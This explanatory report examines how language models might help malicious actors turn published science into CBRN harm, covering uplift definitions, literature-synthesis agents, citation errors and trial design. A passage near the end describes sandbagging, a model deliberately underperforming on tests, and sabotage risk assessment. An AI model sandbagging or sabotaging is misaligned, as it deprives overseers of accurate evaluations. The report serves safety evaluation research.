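# How much language models help malicious actors use technical literature

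## What does it mean for a model to give a malicious actor uplift?

AI developers, governments and biosecurity specialists use the word "uplift" for the help a large language model would give someone who wants to turn published science into a weapon. These models learn patterns from very large collections of text, which lets them answer questions, summarise documents and write. Researchers already rely on them to search and digest scientific papers, and a malicious actor could use them in the same way.

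Most of the science in question is already public. Journals, theses and textbooks carry it, and a search engine will find much of it, so a model that merely repeats a published fact gives its user nothing new. What could it add, then? Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, argue that a model may reduce the time, skill and judgment that a non-expert needs to turn "dispersed information into a coherent plan of action". (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

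Scientists write papers for other specialists, so they assume training and skip steps that every reader in the field would know. Papers also sometimes contradict one another. Using them requires literature synthesis, which means finding, combining and interpreting separate publications to answer a question that none of them answers alone. Graduate students spend years learning to do this. A model that did it on request would save an outsider a great deal of labour, even if it revealed no secret information.

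### With the model and without it

Uplift compares what one actor could do in two situations. For a given actor, a given task and a given amount of time,

uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success with the best other tools.

The baseline is the chance of success without the model, which in most studies means using an internet search instead. Nobody is allowed to carry out the real task for an experiment, so researchers measure a substitute for the chance of success, such as a test score, an expert's grade for a written plan, or the result of a harmless laboratory exercise.

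Every term in the definition can change the answer. Someone with two years may learn from textbooks what a model would explain in a week, so a large gain at one week could shrink to very little at two years. The choice of baseline matters at least as much. Gupta and colleagues compare the model with ordinary internet search, open literature and community forums. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects the wording that developers use, and OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, before chatbots like today's existed.

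In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI, which develops models that anyone can download, instead tests whether its new model, Beam, adds risk beyond comparable downloadable models that already exist. Its trial therefore had no internet-only group. Ten novices used Beam and ten used a rival model, Kimi K3. This design can show which of the two models helps more, but it cannot measure how much either helps beyond a search engine.

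A developer can reasonably compare a new model with those already available, since withholding it achieves little if people can download an equally capable one. But the baseline then rises with every release. Ten successive models could each pass the test by adding only a little to the one before, even if the last gave far more help than an internet search. An earlier framework for judging "marginal risk", in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), avoids this drift because its baseline is the risks and defences that would exist without any open models.

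### Ratio and difference

Even with the comparison fixed, one can report uplift as a ratio or as a difference, and the two can rank the same cases in opposite order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2% and a trained scientist's from 40% to 50%. The novice has the larger uplift as a ratio, because their chance doubled while the scientist's grew by a quarter, but the scientist has the larger uplift as a difference, at ten percentage points to the novice's one. If a thousand people of each kind tried, the model would account for ten extra successes among the novices and a hundred among the scientists. However, many more novices than scientists may be willing to try. With 10,000 novices and 100 scientists, the model would account for a hundred extra successes among the novices and ten among the scientists.

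Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, favour the ratio because it has no units, so readers can compare studies that score different things. The ratio is unstable when few people succeed without the model, and infinite when nobody does. Vaccaro and colleagues propose treating an infinite ratio as a flag for a novel capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, though, zero successes is weak evidence of zero ability, because ten people who each had a 20% chance of success would all fail about one time in nine.

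Gupta and colleagues use a difference instead. They count uplift as material only if it is statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale. On a scale from 0 to 100%, the novice's doubling from 1% to 2% would fall far short of that size threshold, and the scientist's ten points would just meet it. Both approaches have a further problem when plans are scored, because a doubled score does not mean a doubled chance of success. An expert may give one plan 40 points and another 20 because the first is more complete, even though both would fail at the same step.

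### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people send requests to the model. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. People usually alter them by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples to change the model's behaviour or knowledge. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a model from the beginning, so people who could never build a model can still fine-tune one.

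Safeguards are measures to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter their output, and monitor accounts for suspicious use. Filters and monitoring require someone to control access to the model, so a downloaded model keeps only the safeguards its developer built in during training. These built-in refusals miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones. In Reflection AI's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, an expert assessment summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks Recommends Solutions*, concluded that misuse of open-weight models is particularly hard to prevent and trace.

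Refusing more requests also hinders legitimate research, because much of the relevant work is dual-use, meaning that it has a legitimate purpose but its results could also cause harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) gives the example of protein language models, which learn from protein sequences rather than prose. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used them to predict how variants of the virus would fare and whether they would escape immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines. Such predictions could also interest someone who wants to cause harm, but a blanket refusal to discuss them would hinder vaccine designers too.

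### Novices, scientists and states

Anterola and colleagues sort possible attackers into four tiers: novices with some basic science, semi-skilled people at about master's level, expert teams with doctorates and access to a laboratory, and state programmes. Studies differ in whom they recruit as novices, so a finding from one may not hold for the novices in another. For the biological part of their study, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college-level course in a relevant life science and excluded anyone who had completed a degree in the field. Reflection AI recruited people at undergraduate level or below with no scientific or technical education.

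Chan and colleagues expect the gains to differ by actor. A lone individual would get information and help with troubleshooting but would still have to do the physical work, whereas an organised group can pool skills and equipment to act on what it learns. People with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners because they can ask more precise questions and are more likely to notice wrong answers. A state programme already has high capability, so its proportional gain would probably be small. The absolute gain could still matter more there than anywhere else, because the programme has the specialists, data and infrastructure to exploit it. These are reasoned expectations more than measurements, but they show why an uplift figure for a model means little unless it specifies the actor.

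### From intent to harm

Having an intention and a stack of papers is a long way from causing harm. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages and name the main barrier at each. A slightly simplified version of their chain, with the likely contribution of published literature alongside, looks like this:

| Stage | Main barrier | What literature can contribute |
|---|---|---|
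| Choosing an aim | Information | A great deal |
| Gathering information | Information | Nearly everything; literature synthesis belongs here |
| Obtaining materials | Physical access and suppliers' checks | Little beyond background knowledge |
| Production | Skill, practice and equipment | Published methods and explanations, but not the practised hand |
| Delivery | Physical and operational difficulty | Background knowledge only |
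| Avoiding detection | Institutions that screen, monitor and investigate | General accounts of how oversight works |

The barrier at the production stage is largely tacit knowledge, which is know-how that is hard to write down, such as hand skills or an expert's sense of what went wrong. An attacker has to get through every stage, so even a very large gain in the first two may barely change the overall chance of success. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier and that confidence in it creates a false sense of security. The disagreement with more sceptical researchers is largely about how much of this tacit knowledge a model can put into words.

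*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats OpenAI's 2024 distinction between two ways a model might help a malicious actor: it can increase access, by giving someone information and expertise about known threats, or increase novelty, by helping to develop new ones. Literature synthesis mainly concerns access. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (August 2025) identified no credible claim that models were suggesting previously unknown routes to biological weapons, and treated them as making steps on existing routes easier. A year later, Chan and colleagues still knew of no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that experiments then confirmed, although they judged that the barriers between design and physical production were shrinking.

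### Three claims that need different evidence

People who argue about these risks often conflate three claims: that a model can state dangerous facts, that it makes a person more capable, and that it raises expected harm.

A single example is enough to show that a model can state dangerous facts. Red teaming, in which people play the adversary to find out what a system will produce, usually looks for such examples. Vaccaro and colleagues object that most of these exercises stop when harmful text appears and rarely examine what a motivated person could have done with only a web search. Harmful text alone therefore doesn't show that a model gives uplift. A model could also give real help without stating any fact that looks dangerous, by explaining many ordinary ones to someone who would otherwise have given up.

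Uplift is a gain in what a person can do, so measuring it requires a comparison group. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, expert reviewers found expert-quality instruction in all four CBRN fields, but only the radiological plans met the test for material uplift. A developer must also decide how large a gain should count. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company's framework for tying its alarm to "material uplift" without specifying how much uplift is material.

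Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as the number of attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm a success causes. AI's contribution is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten groups a year make an attempt, each with a 1% chance of success, and that a success would injure 1,000 people. The expected harm is 100 injuries a year. If a model doubles the chance of success, the expected harm rises to 200. If ten more groups also try because of the model, it rises to 400. If nobody tries, it is zero, however capable the model has made its users. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calls the growth in attempts "volume uplift" and estimates that it is positive overall for cyberattacks, partly because AI draws in actors who would not otherwise have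 tried.

Such estimates can be checked against breach reports and crime statistics for cyberattacks, but there is almost no comparable data for biology. Anterola and colleagues observe that sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that researchers cannot observe the number of attempts, the chance of completing every stage, or the resulting harm, and they decline to estimate the total. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*, the International AI Safety Report similarly found that models can supply laboratory instructions and help with troubleshooting, but that their effect on real-world risk remains very uncertain. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* records that several developers strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help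 to novices. Failing to rule out uplift is a much weaker finding than measuring it, though it may be enough to justify caution.

### Why most of the evidence concerns biology

Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of people using language models on harmful tasks. Six are purely biological, one covers chemical or biological attacks, one covers CBRN questions generally, and one is about cybersecurity. The rationale for focusing on biology is that an infectious agent can spread beyond where it is released, so a small group could in principle do disproportionate harm, and that the relevant knowledge is in a large civilian literature. In a nuclear plot, the material itself is scarce, so the nuclear scenario that Gupta and colleagues set was about smuggling and had no production stage. Help with reading scientific papers is less useful there.

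Studies concentrate on biology because people fear the greatest harm there. This focus isn't evidence that models help most in that field. When Gupta and colleagues tested one model across all four CBRN fields, it gave the least uplift in biology.

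## How does a model combine scattered papers, and where does it go wrong?

Combining published papers can produce a conclusion that nobody has published, from facts that are all in print. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed this in 1986 with a harmless medical example, decades before anyone could ask a language model to do the same. His example also helps explain why a compilation of public papers could be more sensitive than any of the papers in it.

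### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

In Raynaud's disease, small blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten too readily, usually in the cold. By the mid-1980s, some researchers had reported that patients' blood could be abnormally viscous, or thick. Researchers studying diet had reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Anyone who read both sets of articles might have guessed that fish oil would help Raynaud's patients, but nobody had suggested it in print. Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, compared 25 articles on fish oil with 34 on the blood changes that might relieve Raynaud's, and found no citations connecting the two groups.

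Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, describe how if some researchers show that A affects B and others show that B affects C, then A might affect C. They looked especially for pairs of literatures that never cite each other, because scientists may never have considered them together. The inference is only a hypothesis. Swanson's proposal that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, for example, could have been wrong if fish oil thinned the blood too little to matter, or if thick blood was a by-product of the disease. A controlled trial with 32 patients, which Swanson reported in a later letter, supported the proposal. It concluded that fish oil may improve tolerance to cold and delay the onset of attacks.

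Swanson and Smalheiser also wrote software to find more such pairs. It listed words that appeared in titles from both literatures, except for about 5,000 common ones, and a person then judged which of them pointed to a real connection. Gordon and Lindsay (1996) found the fish-oil link again using word counts from MEDLINE, a large index of biomedical articles. Neither method could determine whether two articles formed an argument. Swanson and Smalheiser thought this judgment required a high level of subject expertise, and a language model can now attempt it.

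The same reasoning works when the conclusion is harmful. Two groups of scientists could each publish a result that is useful and safe by itself, but together the results could imply a way to cause harm that neither group had in mind. A reviewer who checked each paper separately would have no reason to object. This also complicates proposals to withhold dangerous papers from a model's training, since neither paper looks dangerous.

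The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of papers. A thousand papers form about half a million pairs, and two thousand form about two million. Nearly all of these pairs imply nothing of interest, and many of the hypotheses suggested by the rest would fail when tested. But a compilation can be sensitive even if it contains no new inference. If a hundred papers describe rival methods, and a specialist picks out the five that work and puts them in order, the page reveals the specialist's judgment even though every line comes from a public source. A malicious novice would probably gain more from this kind of selection than from a discovery like Swanson's, because it doesn't depend on an untested hypothesis being true.

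### What a model recalls and what it looks up

A language model can answer a scientific question from what it learned in training. This is quick, but the model can't consult the papers themselves, so it tends to blur rare details. It also has no information about anything that appeared after its training ended. Another method, retrieval-augmented generation, uses software to search for documents while the model works and add relevant passages to its input. Many systems use both methods, so one sentence of an answer may come from a retrieved paper and the next from training, with no indication of which is which.

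The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares how well several models answered questions from memory and with a paper-search tool, which "dramatically lifts performance". The questions came from LitQA2, a biology test in which each question usually requires one specific paper. LitQA2 is part of LAB-Bench, a suite of biology research tests, and was the only LAB-Bench test in the report on which at least one model matched or beat human experts. However, the tool's library contained every paper the questions were about, which made the right one much easier to find than it would be on the open web.

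### From a question to a cited answer

PaperQA2, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse, is a well-documented example of how retrieval works. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an agent, meaning that the model chooses which of its tools to use next. Someone could, for example, give such an agent the medical literature of 1985 and ask whether a change in diet could help people with Raynaud's.

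The agent would first have to split the question into smaller ones, such as what is unusual about patients' blood and which foods change it. A search for diet and Raynaud's together would have missed the answer, because nobody had written about fish oil and the disease in the same paper. For each smaller question, the agent picks keywords and collects candidate papers. PaperQA2 can also follow citations, much as scientists do, both to the papers a useful article cites and to later papers that cite it. Skarlinski and colleagues found that this helped the system locate the right source. Following citations would not have led from Raynaud's to fish oil, though, because no citations linked the two topics.

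To rank the text, the software next cuts each paper into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It keeps the passages closest to the question, 30 by default. A language model then reads each one, summarises what it contributes to the question and scores its relevance. This step made PaperQA2 significantly more accurate when a strong model did it, but with some weaker models the system was less accurate than it was without the step.

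The remaining passages may disagree. One trial may find that a supplement works and another that it doesn't, perhaps because the doses or the patients differed. Before writing an answer, the model has to determine whether the results conflict or apply to different conditions. It then drafts the answer from the best summaries and attaches citations. Checking those citations means confirming that each source exists and that it supports the sentence. Software can often do the first, but the second requires a person or system to read and understand the source.

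"Deep research" agents, which the main AI companies now offer, run this process repeatedly across the web and produce a long report. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces such an agent to three actions: searching the web, opening a page and stopping. According to the paper, the main difficulty is reconciling and organising sources, more than finding a single obscure fact. Repeating the process helps because early results suggest what to search for next. Once an agent has read that Raynaud's patients can have viscous blood, it can look for things that make blood less viscous, which it had no reason to do at the start. When Skarlinski and colleagues forced PaperQA2 through a fixed sequence of steps, its accuracy dropped significantly, and they attribute this to it no longer being able to revise a search. Even so, its most accurate runs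 averaged only 1.26 searches per question.

### How well literature agents do

Skarlinski and colleagues compared PaperQA2 with nine people who had, or were working towards, a doctorate in biology or a related science. The 248 multiple-choice questions asked about details found in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. Each person had about a week to answer a share of them, could use any online tool, and had a financial incentive to answer correctly. PaperQA2 got 66.0% of all the questions right and the people 67.7%, a difference well within chance. Counting only the questions each answered, PaperQA2 was right 85.2% of the time and the people 73.8%. PaperQA2 therefore matched the people on correct answers and made roughly half as many mistakes, largely because it declined to answer more than a fifth of the questions. A reader who can't spot a wrong answer benefits a good deal from getting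 no answer instead.

Finding contradictions was harder. A related system checked claims from 93 biology papers against the wider literature and flagged an average of 2.34 contradictions per paper. Experts who saw the system's reasoning agreed with 70% of a sample of these. Skarlinski and colleagues worried that the reasoning had swayed the experts, so they asked experts to judge the same evidence without seeing it. These experts agreed with one another on 75.5% of claims but with the system on only 60.4%, and the researchers suspect the system was overconfident.

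Those results are from 2024. Later benchmarks test stronger models on more realistic tasks. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) replaced multiple-choice questions with open ones and often required the model to find the source itself. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the same kinds of task in an earlier version. Web search helped models considerably in finding papers, patents and clinical trials, but they still struggled to extract information from figures, supplementary files and specialised databases. They could interpret a figure well when given it as an image, but did worse when they had to find it within a paper, and worse again when they had to find the paper too.

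Agents also miss much of what a specialist would include. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven agents found 20.9% of the papers that experts cited in surveys of the same topics. A re-test with three current agents raised the best result to 25.1%, mainly because these agents listed more papers, which made their lists less precise. In *SciExplore* (2026), deep research agents did better than plain models and simpler retrieval systems but were still far from reliable. When building structured tables, OpenAI's agent got the format right 88.9% of the time but recovered only 30.0% of the entries that identify the rows, so a correctly formatted table can still lack most of its contents.

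Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) similarly concluded in *AstaBench* that AI was still far from solving research assistance. They tested 57 agents on more than 2,400 problems from across the research process, some of which involved programming and data analysis. They provided standard search tools so that an agent could not win merely by having access to a better collection of papers.

These scores probably understate what the newest systems can do. LABBench2, for example, tested models including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, all of which have successors. It is unclear how much the gaps would hinder a malicious user. Someone looking for a single workable method may need only a few papers, rather than most of the important ones, as a survey would require, but a missing paper could be the one that explains why the method fails. These benchmarks compare systems with experts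 or with each other, so they do not measure uplift.

### Invented sources and misread ones

Early chatbots often made up references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a study by Walters and Wilder, who asked two OpenAI models for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 had fabricated 18%. Many of the fabricated references paired real researchers' names with nonexistent titles, so checking only the author's name would not have exposed them.

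Web search has reduced this problem but not ended it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links that ten systems from 2025 or earlier gave as sources. It counted a link as invented if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By this measure, the systems invented between 3% and 13% of their links. Two deep research agents together invented 10.7% of theirs, compared with 4.8% for eight simpler systems that searched once and answered. But the agents' combined rate mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied nearly three-quarters of their links and invented 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems, so longer research does not necessarily lead to more invented sources.

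In healthcare and medicine, between 5.3% and 17.4% of links failed to open for the three models that Rao and colleagues compared by field. When the researchers gave the models a tool for checking links, the share of dead or invented links fell below 1%. A smaller model used the same tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

A working link can still lead to a paper that does not support the claim. When Skarlinski and colleagues had PaperQA2 write encyclopedia articles about human genes, experts found that 13.5% of the statements they graded had a citation that did not support them. About half of these 23 statements were reasoning errors, and most of the others probably had support in another source that the article cited. The rate was 24.9% for the corresponding Wikipedia articles, which were written by people.

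Other misreadings come from the model's training. *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* warns that a summary may reflect what a model learned earlier more than the papers it retrieved. Such a mistake is hard to notice because it usually agrees with what people already believe. It especially damages synthesis like Swanson's, which is valuable only because its conclusion isn't already widely believed.

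Cutting papers into passages can remove context. A result may hold only for one species, one dose or one piece of equipment, and the sentence stating this may be several pages away from the passage that matched the search. An experienced scientist would often suspect a missing condition and look for it. A novice is less likely to suspect one, and may not see why it matters after finding it.

The literature is also becoming slightly less trustworthy. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. About one in 2,828 papers contained a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026. These papers are still rare, but an agent that follows citations may encounter references to sources that don't exist.

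### Confident errors that even biologists accepted

Esvelt's *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025) includes a small case study of how people respond to a confident mistake. Esvelt had access to an unpublished report by a group of scientists on the consequences of an unfamiliar line of research, so no model could have learned its findings in training. He asked twelve people with graduate training in biology to forecast those consequences within an hour. Ten, chosen at random, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search, and the other two used web search alone.

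The group with the model averaged 28.5 out of 100, and the group without it averaged 43.5. The difference was not statistically significant, and the group without the model had only two people, so the study is very weak evidence on whether the model helped or hurt. Esvelt used a model to grade the answers. When he graded an old magazine article on a related subject the same way, it scored 36, so most participants did little better than they would have by copying it.

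The model asserted a false premise early on, and most participants accepted it despite their training and built their forecasts on it. When Esvelt, who already knew the report's conclusions, questioned the same model, the summary scored about 80. The model could evidently reach much of the right answer with an informed user, although Esvelt acknowledges that he may have unintentionally given it hints. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored about 5 even with his guidance.

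Esvelt suggests from this that models may pass through stages. At first they cannot explain an unfamiliar danger to anyone. Later they can explain it to an expert who already understands it, then to an expert who doesn't, and finally to an unskilled person. If so, informed experts could detect a dangerous ability before others could use it. One case and two models are weak evidence for a general sequence, and Esvelt notes that a model might skip a stage. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may avoid this mistake. But the trial shows that a capable model and a trained user can still produce a poor answer if neither checks the starting assumption.

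### What synthesis saves and what papers leave out

The most obvious saving is time. *Automating the practice of science* estimates that a person can integrate perhaps a few hundred articles into a review, whereas a language model might handle thousands or even millions, though the upper figure is more a hope than a measurement. PaperQA2 used far fewer, an average of 14.5 papers per question at a cost of one to three dollars, but this still spares the user several hours of reading. In a user study of *SciDaSynth*, a tool for extracting data from papers, people worked more efficiently with a model's help and were about as accurate as people using the ordinary method. Accuracy stayed below 90% either way, even though the questions were simple.

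A model can also help with jargon. Specialists in neighbouring fields often use different words for the same thing, and a newcomer who doesn't know the right term can spend hours on an ordinary search engine without finding a paper that would answer the question. The newcomer can instead describe the problem to a model in plain words and get back the technical term, an explanation, and relevant work in other languages.

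The choice between methods may matter even more. Published papers often describe several ways to do the same thing, and scientists usually present their own method favourably. A graduate student learns from colleagues which methods are dependable. A model can compare the published options and recommend one, and a good recommendation could save an outsider months of failed attempts. But the model has to weigh conflicting evidence, which PaperQA2 did less reliably than looking things up, and an outsider would have trouble telling a good recommendation from a bad one.

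Even a model that combined papers perfectly would be limited by what scientists write down. Laurent and colleagues describe the main text of most research papers as a "curated and incomplete" account of the study. Some of the missing detail is in supplementary files, which models still search less successfully than the main text. Other details are not published at all, because scientists rarely report every failed attempt, the small adjustments they made by eye, or how a sample looked when an experiment was going well. A model may fill such a gap with a sensible inference from similar work or with a guess, and it can state both with the same confidence.

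## How is uplift measured, and how much of it counts as dangerous?

A model that mixes sound inferences with confident guesses could help a malicious actor or waste their time. Researchers try to find out which it does using four kinds of evidence: question sets, expert red teaming, planning trials and laboratory trials. These are listed roughly in order of how realistic they are and how much they cost to repeat, from least to most.

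### Four kinds of evidence

A question set, or benchmark, tests a model on questions with known answers, such as why a described experiment failed. Researchers count how many the model gets right. If human experts answer the same questions, comparing the scores gives some idea of whether the model knows as much as they do. But nobody tries to use the answers, so a high score is evidence only that the model has the knowledge.

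Question sets cost little to rerun but can be expensive to build. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates that the question set LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million, compared with $1.9 million for a laboratory trial with 153 novices in 2025. The Virology Capabilities Test, an exam about troubleshooting virus experiments, cost an estimated $0.4 million. Models now overtake experts on most such exams within months, so developers also have to keep building new ones.

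In expert red teaming, specialists question the model as an attacker might and judge whether its answers are correct and useful. In a related method, experts grade the model's answers to a fixed list of questions. Google, for example, asked specialists to assess an early Gemini model's answers to 50 adversarial questions. Both methods can show that a model gives expert-quality help to someone who knows what to ask. They provide little evidence about how much it helps novices, because an expert's questions already contain some of the expertise. When Esvelt questioned Claude, for instance, his hints may have supplied some of it.

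In a planning trial, some participants use the model and a comparison group does not. Everyone writes a plan for a hazardous task, and experts grade the plans. If the researchers assign people to the groups at random, a large enough difference in grades shows that the model improved the plans, but not that any of them would work. For *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) interviewed researchers with first-hand experience of such studies, many of whom considered paper plans "highly dubious" as a substitute for a realistic threat.

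Participants in a laboratory trial do physical work with harmless materials, and the researchers record which steps they complete. Of the four methods, only this one can show whether a model helps a novice do hands-on work. Such trials can take months to plan and run, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The harmless task may also be easier or harder than the dangerous one it stands for.

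Laboratory trials also have to simplify the task. A job can often be done in several ways, but a laboratory may be able to afford the equipment for only one, in which case the trial can't test whether a model helps participants choose a method. Researchers must also decide whether to give participants a written protocol and test their hand skills, or give them only a goal and test the whole process in less detail.

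Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that any trial compare people working without the model, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The model's solo result shows whether participants contributed anything or just passed on its answers. This helps predict who could misuse the model, because copying an answer takes very little skill.

### Choices that change the result

Two randomised controlled trials (RCTs) of the same model can reach different results because of how the researchers set them up. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the research organisation RAND, is based on interviews with 16 people who had run or were running trials of how models affect human performance. The interviews covered 16 studies, and biology was the most common subject. The smallest study had fewer than 20 participants and the largest nearly 5,000,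 with a median of 110.

Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they decide which of a terrorist's characteristics matter and find other people who share them. Some organisations use their own staff or people with security clearance for convenience. McCaslin and colleagues warn that AI company employees may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers, and that people with clearance may know far more about the subject. These participants may gain less from a model because they would have done well without it, or more because they use it better. Motivation is also hard to imitate. A student may give up much sooner than someone committed to an attack, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest paying bonuses for reaching milestones.

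The control group usually gets an ordinary internet search, but search engines now include AI-written answers. Anthropic has tried to avoid this by limiting a control group to the kind of online resources available in 2023. Control participants may also use a chatbot at home. One of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that patients in a drug trial can rarely get the drug themselves, whereas anyone can get access to a language model. Cheating improves the control group's results, which makes the uplift look smaller than it is. Researchers can lend participants restricted laptops to reduce cheating, or offer an amnesty at the end so that people can admit to it and the researchers can exclude their data.

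Training also has a large effect. Someone who has never used a chatbot may get little out of one, but might do much better after six months of practice. In the 2025 laboratory trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model work out what went wrong. A short course in using AI can reduce this problem, but if only the group with the model takes it, the researchers would mistake any biology learned in the course for help from the model. Giving both groups the course avoids this.

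A longer trial gives participants more time to learn, but it also gives the developer more opportunity to change the model. One interviewee noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests midway through the team's work, even though its name had stayed the same. If such a change affects everyone at once, the trial still measures the effect of access to a changing service, but if it affects only some participants, the comparison becomes unreliable.

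Participants know whether they are using a model, and their expectations may change how hard they work or how much they trust the answers. Researchers can't easily hide this from them, but they can hide from graders which plans came from the group with the model. A grader who knew might look harder for signs of uplift, or dismiss polished writing as the model's work.

Small trials can miss large effects. Suppose 20% of people can complete a task without a model and 40% can with one. If a trial puts ten people in each group, there is more than a one-in-five chance that the group with the model will do no better than the other group. A trial would need about 130 people in each group to have a 95% chance of detecting this doubling.

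Vaccaro and colleagues recommend aiming for that 95%, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They suggest planning the trial around the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold gain as an example. That seems too high for many tasks. If 20% of people succeed without the model, a fivefold gain would mean that everyone who used it succeeded, and a trial designed to detect only a gain that large could easily miss a doubling.

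A trial that finds no significant difference hasn't shown that there is none. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers choose the largest uplift they would consider harmless and check whether the data exclude anything larger. A small trial will usually fail this test because its results are consistent with anything from no uplift to a large one. Researchers must set the limit before they see the data, or they could choose one that makes the model look safe. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes keep a confidential register of study plans, since publishing them in advance could reveal sensitive methods.

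### What a low score can hide

Suppose two models each score 50% on a 100-question exam, the first because it refuses to answer 50 questions and the second because it gets 50 wrong. The first may know all 100 answers. McCaslin and colleagues warn that developers who report only results with safeguards switched on can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

Testing a model without its safeguards is the better guide to what it can do, while testing it with them shows what an ordinary customer would get. Capability matters more for an open-weight model, because people who download it can change how it behaves. The developer of a closed model needs both results, because the difference between them indicates how much more help users could get if the safeguards failed.

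A model can also score badly because of weak elicitation, meaning the testers put too little skill or effort into getting its best performance. They might give it one attempt and no search tool, while a determined user would give it a search tool and try ten times. Readers can't tell weak elicitation from a weak model unless the developer describes the test. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) says in the plan for a working group on biology evaluations that a result applies to the whole system, including its instructions, settings, tools and safeguards, and to the procedure used to test it.

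Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Vaccaro and colleagues describe "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms, hiding an ability that may appear after release. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists tests of how a model tends to behave and tests of whether it can do specialised work as separate categories, but sandbagging would make behaviour and ability hard to tell apart. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers this possibility for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model in February 2026. In assessing whether the model might sabotage work inside the company, Anthropic concluded that the model's ability to deceive was not great enough to invalidate the evidence.

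### Attempts at common standards

Developers publish their safety test results in model reports, often called system cards. These often omit basic details. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that it was very difficult to tell from the reports whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or wrote a detailed plan.

The first version of STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. They cover the threat the test is relevant to, how the testers wrote and graded it, how they elicited the model's performance, the model's score, the scores of people or another baseline, and the developer's conclusions. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. Developers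 may leave out hazardous details if an independent body sees them and confirms this in the report.

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test could get full marks if the developer described it completely. Its main criteria also don't cover trials with human participants, for which it offers only preliminary advice. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed et al., 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because their documentation was among the most detailed. Even these reports were weak on giving examples of test questions and describing elicitation, which readers need to judge whether a low score means low ability.

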